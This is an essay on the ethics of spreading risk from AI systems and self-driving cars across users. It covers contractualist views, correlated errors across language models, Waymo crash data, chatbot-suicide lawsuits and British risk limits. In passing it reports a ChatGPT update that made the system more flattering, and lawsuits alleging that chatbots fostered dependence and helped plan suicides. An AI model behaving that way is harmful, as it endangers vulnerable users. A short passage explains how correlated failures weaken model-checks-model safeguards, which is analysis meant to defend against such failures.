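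New technology may make users' risks more equal but also expose many of them to harm at once. In an example from Bernard and colleagues, a better navigation system makes up for differences in driving skill, but a software bug could make it fail in every car on the same day. An AI system that gave all patients equally good medical advice could likewise make their risks more equal but expose them all to the same error.

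### Whether large events should count for more

The public supports catastrophe aversion less than regulators once assumed. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed later surveys and found more evidence against this than for it. In one survey, 222 people considered whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

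Such answers are a poor guide to Release C. Most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 lives, and the wording can reverse the results. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When the options described deaths, 78% of subjects chose a gamble that might save everyone or no one, but when equivalent options described lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. People may also respond less and less to each additional death, which could explain why they accept catastrophes but wouldn't justify doing so.

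A better argument for extra caution is that large events destroy things the survivors need. The US president and vice president do not travel together. If each flight had a one in a million chance of crashing, flying separately would reduce the chance of losing both from one in a million to one in a trillion, although it would nearly double the chance of losing at least one. Flying separately seems sensible because replacing both leaders at once would be much harder than replacing one. Release C could similarly kill many of the people who run a country's hospitals and power stations.

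The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three hazards that each have an expected death toll of 200. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would give priority to the first, which could kill about two-thirds of the US population, because he thinks the harm to society would be much more than a million times that of losing 200 people.

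However, this is a reason to count more harms, and it does not require giving each death more weight. If patients die because a catastrophe has killed their doctors, those patients belong in the total too. Once the evaluator includes them, Release C has a higher expected harm than Release A, so even a utilitarian would prefer Release A.

Counting the future people who would be lost can make a much larger difference. Curran cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that at least 100 trillion people are still to come, in expectation. On that estimate, a 1 in 10 million chance of human extinction means an expected loss of at least ten million future lives. Release C as described would not end humanity, since most people do not use the system, but a similar failure that reached everyone might.

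Fleurbaey calls catastrophe avoidance an "illusion" and suggests that it appeals to us only because we worry about later generations. In his framework, the population already includes any future people who matter, but he also assumes that the population is fixed. Extinction would prevent people from existing, so we cannot use his framework to judge how bad that would be.

Some analysts have proposed weighting the deaths themselves, so that an accident with N deaths counts as N^α, where α is greater than 1. If α is 1.2, the ten separate deaths in Release A count as 10, while the expected weighted total for Release C is 0.0000001 × 100,000,000^1.2, or about 398. An evaluator who used this formula would accept almost 400 separate deaths to avoid Release C. Each of those people would lose just as much as a victim of the larger accident, so the extra weight needs some justification beyond the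 victims' own losses.

Slovic and colleagues argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that there was not enough evidence for any formula that bases an accident's impact on society only on the number of deaths, partly because accidents also serve as signals about the future. A single death caused by a widely used AI model might matter more than a larger accident with a familiar cause, because it could reveal a flaw that endangers millions of other users.

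The economists Bommier and Zuber offer a different formula, in which each additional survivor adds less value than the one before. In one version, the first survivor adds 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. If exactly one of two people will survive, the score is 1, but if they live or die together on a coin toss, the expected score is 0.75. The formula gives great weight to saving the last survivors. It also implies that a person's death matters less when more people survive, which a contractualist would reject because the victim's own loss is the same however many others survive.

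Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives further grounds for caution. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians may delay precautions that have immediate costs but bring benefits much later. Both are reasons to correct for neglect, even if every death counts equally. Sunstein also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, which matters for Release C because a developer could hardly verify a 1 in 10 million probability for a failure that has never happened.

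### Catastrophes and individual complaints

The argument from future people relies on adding up losses across people. Curran asks what follows for those who reject or limit such aggregation. In the paper's main example, a philanthropist, Arthur, can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill all 100 million people in a country. In expectation, it would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

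An ex ante evaluator who rejects aggregation would fund the treatment. Each patient will certainly die without it, while the research reduces each citizen's risk of death by only 5 in 10 million. For someone with 40 years left to live, that reduction adds about ten minutes of life expectancy.

A limited aggregationist could reach a different answer if the citizens' complaints were relevant to the patients'. Curran argues that they are not, using the case of Harry, who sees a child choking across a dangerous road. Harry must help even though he runs a very small risk of being hit. He may not put so small a risk to himself ahead of the child's life, so a complaint about such a risk is not relevant to a complaint about probable death.

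An ex post evaluator would fund the research if the citizens' risks were independent, because Arthur could then expect about 50 more people to die without it. But when all the citizens face one shared catastrophe, either nobody dies or all 100 million do. Each citizen's complaint is still worth only about ten minutes, because the research is so unlikely to make any difference. If he funded the research, Arthur would have to tell the patients that he let them die for something that would almost certainly save no one. Curran concludes that Arthur should treat the patients on the ex post view too.

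In the invented releases, the same reasoning gives the worst-off user in Release A a complaint worth nearly 40 years, but even the worst-off user in Release C a complaint worth only 2.1 minutes. An ex post contractualist would therefore make every user give up a month to prevent the deaths in Release A, but would not make them give up five minutes to prevent the catastrophe in Release C, even if the system had eight billion users.

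Curran does not find such differences very counterintuitive, because expected values matter only insofar as they track what we can reasonably expect to happen. But a developer could exploit these differences by making every user's fate in Release A depend on the same random draw, which would turn it into Release C. No user would be safer and the expected number of deaths would still be ten, but the strongest complaint would almost vanish.

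Small risks of catastrophe also accumulate. If developers made 10,000 releases like Release C to the same users, the chance that one of them killed everybody would be about 0.1%, and each user's complaint against the whole series would be worth about 15 days of life. A contractualist who assesses general principles could take this into account. Curran also notes that the strength of a complaint depends on how much an intervention reduces the risk, not on how high the initial risk was. A safeguard that reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth nearly five months of life to each person, so Curran's argument gives much less reason to neglect it.

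### One flaw, many users

AI systems often create correlated harm because a company can run the same model for all its users and update it for all of them at once. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so their mistakes vary less than those of a thousand doctors would. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering introduced a shared flaw of this kind.

A shared flaw may harm only some users, since they ask different questions and not every question triggers it. But their risks are still linked if the developer does not know whether the flaw exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw that would give each of 100 million users an independent one in a million risk of death. Each user's overall risk is 1 in 10 million, as in Releases A and C. The table compares the three cases.

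| | Release A | Possible fault | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | About ten | About 100 if the fault exists, otherwise none | 100 million or none |
| Chance of any death | 99.995% | 10% | 0.00001% |
| Worst-off user's discounted loss | Almost 40 years | 4 years | 2.1 minutes |
| Expected loss on Fleurbaey's criterion, counting only users | 2 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

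In the middle case, the correlation between any two users' risks is less than one in a million, but the standard deviation of the number of deaths is about 30, compared with about three in Release A. As Bernard and colleagues point out, correlations between pairs of people do not fully describe how risks in a larger group depend on one another.

Different companies' systems can also share flaws. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers who all adopt the same hiring algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's previous method. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data made several systems more likely to fail the same people.

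Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a qualified applicant who applies to all ten has a 1 in 10 billion chance of being rejected by every one. If they use the same system, the chance is 1 in 10. She can expect one wrongful rejection on average either way, but being rejected by all ten is much more than ten times as bad as being rejected by one. An ex ante evaluator therefore has reason to object to the shared system, because the correlation makes each applicant's own prospects worse, whereas in Release C it only links each person's fate to other people's.

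Recent measurements suggest that different language models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The result was almost the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. GPT-4o is now old, so the exact figure may not hold for current systems.

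Asking several models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Although at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

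Shared errors also weaken safeguards that use one model to check another. If each model fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). If each misses 1% of dangerous requests, both would miss 1 in 10,000 when their failures are independent, about 1 in 480 with a correlation of 0.2, and about 1 in 130 with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation between forecasting errors may not carry over to safety failures, so a developer would need to measure how often its own models miss the same requests.

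*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. As models improve, users may therefore see fewer errors, but a second model may become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

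## Systems that save more people than they harm, but not the same people

Releases A to D harm users without preventing any deaths, so withholding them causes nobody a grave loss. Self-driving cars are different because people also die without them. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year in a country of 400 million, and self-driving cars would kill 10,000, none of whom would have died otherwise. If everyone is equally exposed to traffic, switching to self-driving cars reduces each person's yearly risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000.

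The assumption that the victims are different people is more realistic than it seems. If the two sets of deaths were independent, only about one of the 10,000 people killed by automated cars would also have died under human driving. The real overlap would be larger, because some roads are dangerous for both human drivers and automated cars.

Utilitarians and prioritarians favour the switch because 30,000 fewer people die, and it makes no difference to them who those people are. Ex ante contractualists favour it because each person's expected loss falls by about 26 hours of life a year, so each person has a complaint against keeping human drivers but none against automated cars.

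The ex post contractualist cares whether the victims are the same people. If the 10,000 were among the 40,000, the switch would make nobody worse off and nobody could object. Because they are different people, 10,000 will each lose about 40 years of life because of the switch, while 40,000 would each lose as much without it. The strongest complaints on each side are therefore equal. Endörfer, like Scanlon, favors the larger group in such a tie, so the ex post contractualist should accept automated cars.

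She could reach the same conclusion by ranking people from worst off to best off under each option, as Steuwer suggests. The first 10,000 places are equally bad under both options, but the next 30,000 are deaths only under human driving.

### Killing and failing to save

These verdicts all treat a death that a car causes like a death that it fails to prevent. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) draw on Philippa Foot's distinction between negative rights (not to be harmed) and positive rights (to be helped). A doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients rather than to one who needs the whole dose, but may not kill one patient to save five with his organs. Negative rights generally take priority however many people are on each side. If releasing automated cars is like killing the patient for his organs, saving 40,000 people cannot justify killing 10,000.

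Hübner and White also recall John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed for organs whenever a doctor could save two or more patients with transplants. Everyone is more likely to gain an organ than to lose their life, yet almost nobody would accept the scheme, so better prospects for everyone do not seem enough to justify killing.

An ex ante contractualist can reject the lottery using Frick's decomposition test, because the surgeon would have to justify certain death to a particular unwilling person. Automated cars pass this test, perhaps too easily. In the earlier ambulance case, a driver who refuses to brake for a pedestrian has to justify this to the pedestrian. If software drove the ambulance, it would follow a rule that people chose when the rule improved everyone's prospects, and no human decision would remain to be tested. But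 the pedestrian's position is the same in both cases, so the test should cover whatever the software will predictably do to the people in front of it.

Whether a release counts as killing also depends on who makes the decision. A taxi company endangers people whether it keeps its drivers or replaces them with software. Foot thought that someone who can only choose whom to harm should harm as few people as possible, so the company should switch. A developer with no cars on the road can avoid killing anyone by never releasing its system. For this developer, the distinction between killing and failing to save matters, but few people would give it unlimited weight, since that would also forbid a vaccine that kills one person and saves 40,000. If killing one person is as hard to justify as failing to save two or three, the release is still permissible, because it saves four people for each person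 it kills.

### Everyone's risk has to fall

Hübner and White criticise an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that self-interested people would choose cars that minimise the number of victims. It runs as follows:

1. If each owner chose how her car behaves in a crash, every owner would do best to protect herself, whatever the others chose.
2. If all owners did this, each would be less safe than if all their cars minimised harm, so everyone has reason to want one compulsory rule.
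3. Nobody knows what position she will occupy in a future crash, so she should consider every position equally likely.
4. The rule that harms the fewest people then gives her the best chance of escaping harm.

The third step closely resembles Harsanyi's assumption that one has an equal chance of being anybody. But people know a good deal about their positions in traffic, and a rule that reduces total deaths may increase the risk to someone who never rides in an automated car.

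Suppose 300 million people in the example ride in the cars and 100 million never do. Total deaths still fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but the risk moves from one group to the other.

| Group | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with automated cars | Change in each person's expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million riders | 36,000 | 3,000 | 39 hours less |
| 100 million non-users | 4,000 | 7,000 | 11 hours more |

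Each non-user now has a complaint, so the simple ex ante argument no longer works. An ex ante contractualist would still permit the cars, because a rider denied them loses more in expectation than a non-user exposed to them. But suppose there were only 10 million non-users and the numbers of deaths stayed the same. Each non-user would lose about 105 hours a year in expectation, far more than any rider would gain. The ex ante contractualist would then have to forbid the cars, even though they would save a net 30,000 lives.

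An ex post contractualist who breaks ties by counting would permit the cars in both versions. Ex post contractualism is usually the more restrictive view, but here the ex ante view forbids a system because its risks are unevenly spread.

### Passengers, pedestrians and older cars

The number of deaths also doesn't show who created the danger. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* describes three students who race home from a party and leap over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where Sven is walking. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not steer towards Sven, even though doing so would endanger one person instead of three. The students do not deserve to die, but their recklessness forced the driver to choose, and it would be unfair for Sven to be harmed because of it.

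Kauppinen adapts an idea from Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence. McMahan holds that even a careful driver whose car goes out of control is to some degree liable to bear the harm, because she chose to do something she knew could endanger others. Kauppinen concludes that designers should by default program cars so that the higher chance of harm falls on the user and not on an innocent outsider.

The argument is weaker for a robotaxi passenger than for a driver. She has no control over the car, and if it is safer than the one she would otherwise have driven, her choice reduced the danger to other people. The company has much more control, but it can bear only a financial cost.

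Kauppinen also thinks that people are better than software at quickly judging who is responsible for a dangerous situation. This gives some reason to restrict automated driving where there are many pedestrians or human drivers, but that reason would have to outweigh the reduction in total risk, which is 30,000 deaths a year in the invented example.

Outsiders include people in other vehicles. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* considers the years when automated and human-driven cars will share the roads. In one case, a human-driven bus with 31 people on board swerves into the path of an automated car on a cliffside road. If the car continues, there is about a 90% chance that the bus driver will lose control and everyone on the bus will die. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its one passenger has a 10% chance of dying.

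Software that always prioritized its own passenger would continue, and the expected number of deaths would be about 28. Neither ex ante nor ex post evaluation supports this. Each person on the bus faces nine times the risk that the passenger would face at the wall, so an ex ante contractualist can reject continuing without considering how many people are on the bus.

Berkey adds that the first automated cars will probably belong to richer people. If manufacturers programmed the cars to favour passengers systematically, they would shift risk onto poorer people in older vehicles, which Berkey considers unfair. But Berkey thinks that once one firm sells such cars, it is probably permissible for its competitors to do the same. One unscrupulous manufacturer would therefore release all the others from their duty, leaving people in older vehicles with little protection. A compulsory rule would be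 safer, for much the same reason that Gogoll and Müller give.

Hübner and White argue that a car may minimise harm among people already involved in a crash, but may not swerve into uninvolved people, such as a pedestrian on the pavement or customers in a café, even to save a larger number. They offer two definitions of an uninvolved person. The first is anyone who would be unharmed if the car took no action. The second is anyone who could reasonably expect to be safe where she is and has not accepted the dangers of traffic. They do not choose between these definitions, although a motorist in the next lane is uninvolved on the first and involved on the second.

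The constraint can worsen everyone's prospects. If everybody were a passenger as often as a pedestrian, and 200 passengers died because of the constraint for every 50 pedestrians it saved, each person would be safer without it. An ex ante contractualist would then have to drop it. Hübner and White reply that people also want to be sure that in some places no car will ever target them. They add that other road users can more easily predict a car that follows fixed constraints, which might prevent some crashes and so reduce the number of deaths the constraint causes.

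### Fairness in a car's route

Self-driving cars also distribute risk in ordinary traffic through how much room they leave on each side. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles. The middle position minimised the chance of a collision, but any collision would kill everyone in both vehicles involved. On average, people moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer occupants, accepting a higher chance of a collision so that fewer people would die if one happened.

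They did this to about the same extent when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car. This is surprising because in earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes, most people preferred to buy cars that would protect them. But Krügel and Uhl's participants risked nothing by being generous, and only 1,807 of 4,104 passed both comprehension questions.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that makes such trade-offs. At each moment, the algorithm generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each would pose to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on factors such as speed, mass, angle of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not on age or sex. The algorithm excludes paths above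 a maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative. It then chooses the path that scores best on a measure that normally combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination.

The cost of risk has four parts:

- the average risk across all road users
- the average difference in risk between any two of them
- the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is
- a deduction for the risk to road users who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

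The first two parts can conflict. Suppose three road users face the risks below, in units of one in 100,000, and the other two parts are the same for every path.

| Path | Risks to the three people | Average risk | Average difference | Cost with equal weights | Cost if equality counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 |

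With equal weights, the algorithm chooses path 3. If equality counts double, it chooses path 1, although all three people would be safer on path 3. This choice violates ex ante Pareto and seems hard to justify to any of the three. Designers can avoid this by giving equality less weight, but they must then accept more cases in which one person bears most of the risk.

The first two parts are ex ante because they use each person's own risk. The third is closer to ex post evaluation because it gives a possible victim's harm its full weight. But it counts a one in a billion chance of a grave injury as much as a one in ten chance, which is further than most ex post contractualists would go. Steuwer's method of discounting for the worst-off person would avoid this.

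Geisslinger and colleagues analysed the algorithm in 2,000 traffic scenarios. Such an analysis can show how the weights shift risk between groups, but people still have to decide which weights are fair. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that most planning methods consider risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective or assume that it is the same for everyone. It proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users, because reducing the risk calculated from the vehicle's perspective may not reduce the risk to each person around it.

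### What the crash data show

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes the most detailed figures on how automated driving affects different groups. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had been in about 182 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the about 1,023 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and nine injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

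These reductions matter for the ex ante argument because they suggest that the risk to non-users has fallen along with the risk to passengers. Waymo's service so far does not seem to match the invented example in which non-users are worse off.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and it adjusts the human injury figures for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Because the human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, the comparison is appropriate for a regulator who wants to know what happens if robotaxis replace the drivers now on the road, but it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober and attentive taxi driver.

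Waymo produced this analysis itself, but researchers at an institute funded by insurers reached a similar conclusion, using some mileage data from Waymo. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police and found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle and 40% less likely to be hit from behind.

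None of this establishes how many deaths automated cars prevent. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to test the effect on deaths separately. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), American traffic kills between 1.1 and 1.4 people per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none about 15% of the time. The fall from 40,000 deaths to 10,000 in the invented example therefore remains an assumption.

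Automated cars appear to partly replace one set of victims with another. Rear-end collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, but about 48% of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which uses data covering all American operators, also finds that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Jang compares only the mix of crashes, not how often they happen.

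Jang also found that nobody was inside the automated vehicle in 52% of driverless crashes. Human drivers' crashes are more likely to injure someone, but empty vehicles account for about 42% of this difference. Having nobody inside to injure is a benefit, but it does not make the car safer for a cyclist. Waymo's pedestrian and cyclist figures are better evidence about non-users because they count injuries outside the car.

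Crash counts can still miss dangers to non-users. Investigators documented Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo updated its software, but most of the reported incidents happened after the update, so on 6 November 2026 the US road safety regulator began to examine whether it had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record, an online registry. Waymo reported no collisions, so these incidents do not affect its injury figures, but they expose children crossing in front of buses to a risk that the children did not choose and gain little from.

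### Chatbots that may prevent some suicides and contribute to others

A chatbot might talk one person out of suicide and contribute to another person's death. The strongest complaint on both sides would be death, so an ex post contractualist who lets numbers decide between equally strong complaints would permit the chatbot if it prevented more suicides than it caused. An ex ante contractualist would ask whether it improved each user's prospects. If it helped lonely people but endangered people with delusions, those with delusions could object even if the total number of suicides fell.

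A developer can change how a chatbot responds without withdrawing it. Suppose one version prevents 300 suicides a year and contributes to 100, while a more cautious version prevents 290 and contributes to 20. The first version would be justified if the only alternative were no chatbot, because it saves a net 200 people, but the cautious version saves a net 270. A positive net effect is therefore a poor defence for a developer that had a safer version available.

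With the cautious version, ten people die whom the first version would have saved, perhaps because the chatbot gave them a helpline number when they needed to keep talking. Their families would have trouble recognising this as a harm, let alone proving it, whereas the families of people whom a chatbot encouraged to kill themselves may have a transcript as evidence. A developer that responds mainly to lawsuits and bad publicity might therefore make its system too cautious for some of the people it could help.

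Nobody knows the net effect of chatbots on suicide, and OpenAI's figures on distressed users do not measure it. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% of whom said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. But the students had all chosen to use Replika, there was no comparison group, and the survey could not include anyone who had killed themselves with a chatbot's help.

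National statistics are unlikely to settle the question. About 49,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States, and chance alone would make this number vary by about 220 in either direction. A net change of 200 deaths would be too small to detect, as would the net reduction of 100 from a chatbot that prevented 2,000 suicides and contributed to 1,900.

If about 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, a randomised trial would need roughly 2.5 million people in each of two groups for a year to detect a 20% change in either direction. A company with a billion users could reach that size by introducing a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first. It would need a lawful way to link accounts to death records, and it would learn only the effect of the safeguard, not of the chatbot as a whole.

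### What people are owed after a permissible risk

Even if a release was justified, some of the people it harms may deserve more than an explanation. Endörfer argues that an ex ante contractualist cannot account for this, using a case in which Jeb, the Amish farmer, this time loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. As in the earlier flight-path case, ten million people faced the same one in a million risk. A payment of $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. Endörfer uses "compensation" to mean whatever we owe Jeb after the accident, whether or not anybody wronged him.

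Under ex post compensation, only the injured are paid, and each receives $500,000. Under ex ante compensation, all ten million people receive 50 cents in advance, and the injured receive nothing more. The expected payment is 50 cents either way, so a risk-neutral person has no reason beforehand to prefer one scheme. If the advance payment rose to a dollar, she would choose it. An ex ante contractualist would then have to tell Jeb that his dollar was all he was owed, which Endörfer calls the callousness objection.

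Rahul Kumar suggests that we would still have a general duty to help Jeb after the accident. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only emergency care, Jeb remains much worse off than he needs to be. If it covers everything that $500,000 would, the ex post contractualist can also rely on it to permit flying, and the ex ante view would lose its advantage of forbidding less. But Endörfer's second point works only for injuries that money can make up for. When the harm is death, the ex ante view would still permit many activities that the ex post view forbids.

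Another reply is that people fear being left without compensation, or are averse to risk more generally, and so would choose the $500,000. Endörfer thinks they would accept a slightly larger advance payment instead. For example, if Jeb's injury is equivalent to losing half of a million-dollar fortune, and the value of money to him grows logarithmically, he would accept about 70 cents in advance rather than the promise of full compensation.

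This calculation also gives the ex ante contractualist a better reply. Paying everyone 70 cents costs $7 million, whereas compensating the ten people we expect to be injured costs $5 million. For $7 million, one could promise full compensation and also pay everyone 20 cents in advance, which would leave each person with better prospects than 70 cents alone. The same is true of any larger budget, so anyone at all averse to risk can always object to a scheme that pays only in advance. Endörfer says the extra cost would not matter much to anyone who had to pay it, but this objection comes from the people at risk.

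The reply is still somewhat callous. Jeb gets his $500,000 because he would have wanted insurance, not because he lost an arm, so a person who liked taking risks could still end up with a dollar and no further claim. An ex post contractualist avoids this because she considers the victim's actual loss. On Endörfer's version of her view, flying becomes permissible once compensation reduces Jeb's loss below what travellers would lose from a ban.

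Endörfer accepts that compensation does not make everything permissible. People may not shoot at strangers' legs and then pay for the damage, because this is objectionable whatever the victims receive. If compensation is extremely expensive, those who must pay for it may also have strong complaints.

Death is the hardest case for both views, because any payment goes to somebody other than the victim. Money can make up for some of the relatives' own losses. Since 1988, the United States has used a tax on each vaccine dose to compensate people injured by vaccines and their families, without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. The administrators of a similar fund for AI systems would have to decide which deaths a system contributed to, which is much harder for a suicide after months of conversation than for a reaction to a vaccine.

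### Lawsuits over chatbot deaths

The families who have sued chatbot companies mostly claim that the death was wrongful because the product was defective or the company negligent. They do not argue that they should receive compensation for a permissible risk.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot and that the company had failed to protect him. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so the judge did not find that the chatbot caused his death. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several others, which leaves the question of causation undecided.

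The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. Both accounts could be partly true, since a system can recommend a helpline many times and still give harmful answers in between. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides. No jury had decided any of these cases by the end of January 2026.

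In a December 2025 suit, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her and himself. Adams was not the user, so if the allegation is true, her position was closer to Jeb's than to that of a user who accepted some risk for the service. OpenAI could not answer her estate by pointing to terms of use she had never agreed to, or to benefits other people received from ChatGPT.

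## What each view implies for limits on acceptable risk

A court considers a death after it has happened, whereas a regulator who limits risk before a system's release has to decide how dangerous the system may be and whether that limit depends on how many people will use it.

### Limits for a system with N users

Suppose N users each face an independent yearly risk of death, p. Each has L years left to live and gains a benefit b from the system, measured in time. There are several ways to limit p:

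- **Ex ante contractualism:** each user's prospects improve if b is greater than pL, so p may be at most b/L.
- **A cap on expected deaths:** the expected number of deaths is Np, so keeping it to K or fewer requires p to be at most K/N.
- **A cap on the chance of any death:** keeping 1 − (1 − p)^N below q requires p to be below 1 − (1 − q)^(1/N), which is about q/N when q is small.
- **Ex post contractualism:** the worst-off user's discounted complaint is L multiplied by the chance that anyone dies, and the strongest complaint against withholding the system is b. The chance of any death may therefore be at most b/L, so p may be at most about b/(LN).

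The ex post contractualist's limit is thus the ex ante limit divided by the number of users. The table gives the highest yearly risk per user that each rule allows, assuming that the system saves each user an hour a year, users have 40 years left to live, K is ten and q is 1%.

| Limit | 10,000 users | 100 million users | 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante contractualism | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 350,000 |
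| At most ten expected deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 120 million |
| At most a 1% chance of any death | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 120 billion |
| Ex post contractualism | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 35 trillion | 1 in 420 trillion |

With 1.2 billion users, the ex ante limit would permit about 3,400 deaths a year in return for saving each user an hour. The ex post contractualist's limit is so low that no developer could show that a system meets it.

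A cap on expected deaths protects the users of small systems poorly. If a system has 10,000 users, a cap of ten expected deaths lets it expose each user to 350 times the risk that an hour's benefit would justify. The cap is stricter than the ex ante limit only for systems with more than about 3.5 million users, so a regulator who uses such a cap also needs a limit on each user's risk.

None of the theories discussed so far implies a fixed cap on deaths. A utilitarian would let the permitted number of deaths grow with the number of users, because the total benefit grows too. Contractualists don't compare totals. The best case for a cap may be practical, since a regulator can estimate deaths more easily than a chatbot's value to each user, and may not trust the developer's estimate of that value.

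An ex post evaluator need not make the limit depend on N. An ex post prioritarian who uses the earlier square-root scale would set the limit at b/(2L), or about 1 in 700,000, for any number of users. Ex post contractualism is extremely strict because it combines ex post evaluation with a rule against adding up small benefits.

All these formulas assume independent risks. If either all users die or none do, as in Release C, the expected number of deaths is still Np, but the chance of any death is only p. A rule that allowed at most a 1% chance of any death would then permit a 1% chance of killing all 100 million users. A regulator who wants to prevent this also has to limit how many people a single event can kill.

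### British limits on individual risk

Safety regulators in other industries have used numerical limits on risk for decades. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001, set out widely used limits. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as generally unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, which in British law means that further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

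These are ex ante criteria because they concern one person's risk, regardless of how many others share it. HSE describes the upper limit as based on equity and the rules for lower risks as based mainly on utility. Unlike the ex ante contractualist's limit, HSE's upper limit doesn't depend on how much the exposed person benefits. Someone with a fatal disease might sensibly accept a drug with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, while someone who gains nothing from a nearby factory has reason to object to a much smaller risk.

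HSE notes that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because activities that come close to them usually cause public concern for other reasons. In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 388,565 for service-sector workers.

The lower boundary is the more troubling one for AI. A system with 1.2 billion users could expose each to a 1 in a million annual risk of death and still be at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, but we should expect 1,200 of them to die each year. HSE developed its figure for a country of fewer than 60 million people, where even a risk imposed on everyone would cause fewer than 60 deaths a year. The size of the population limited total deaths without anyone having to set a limit, but it no longer does so when a company serves users worldwide.

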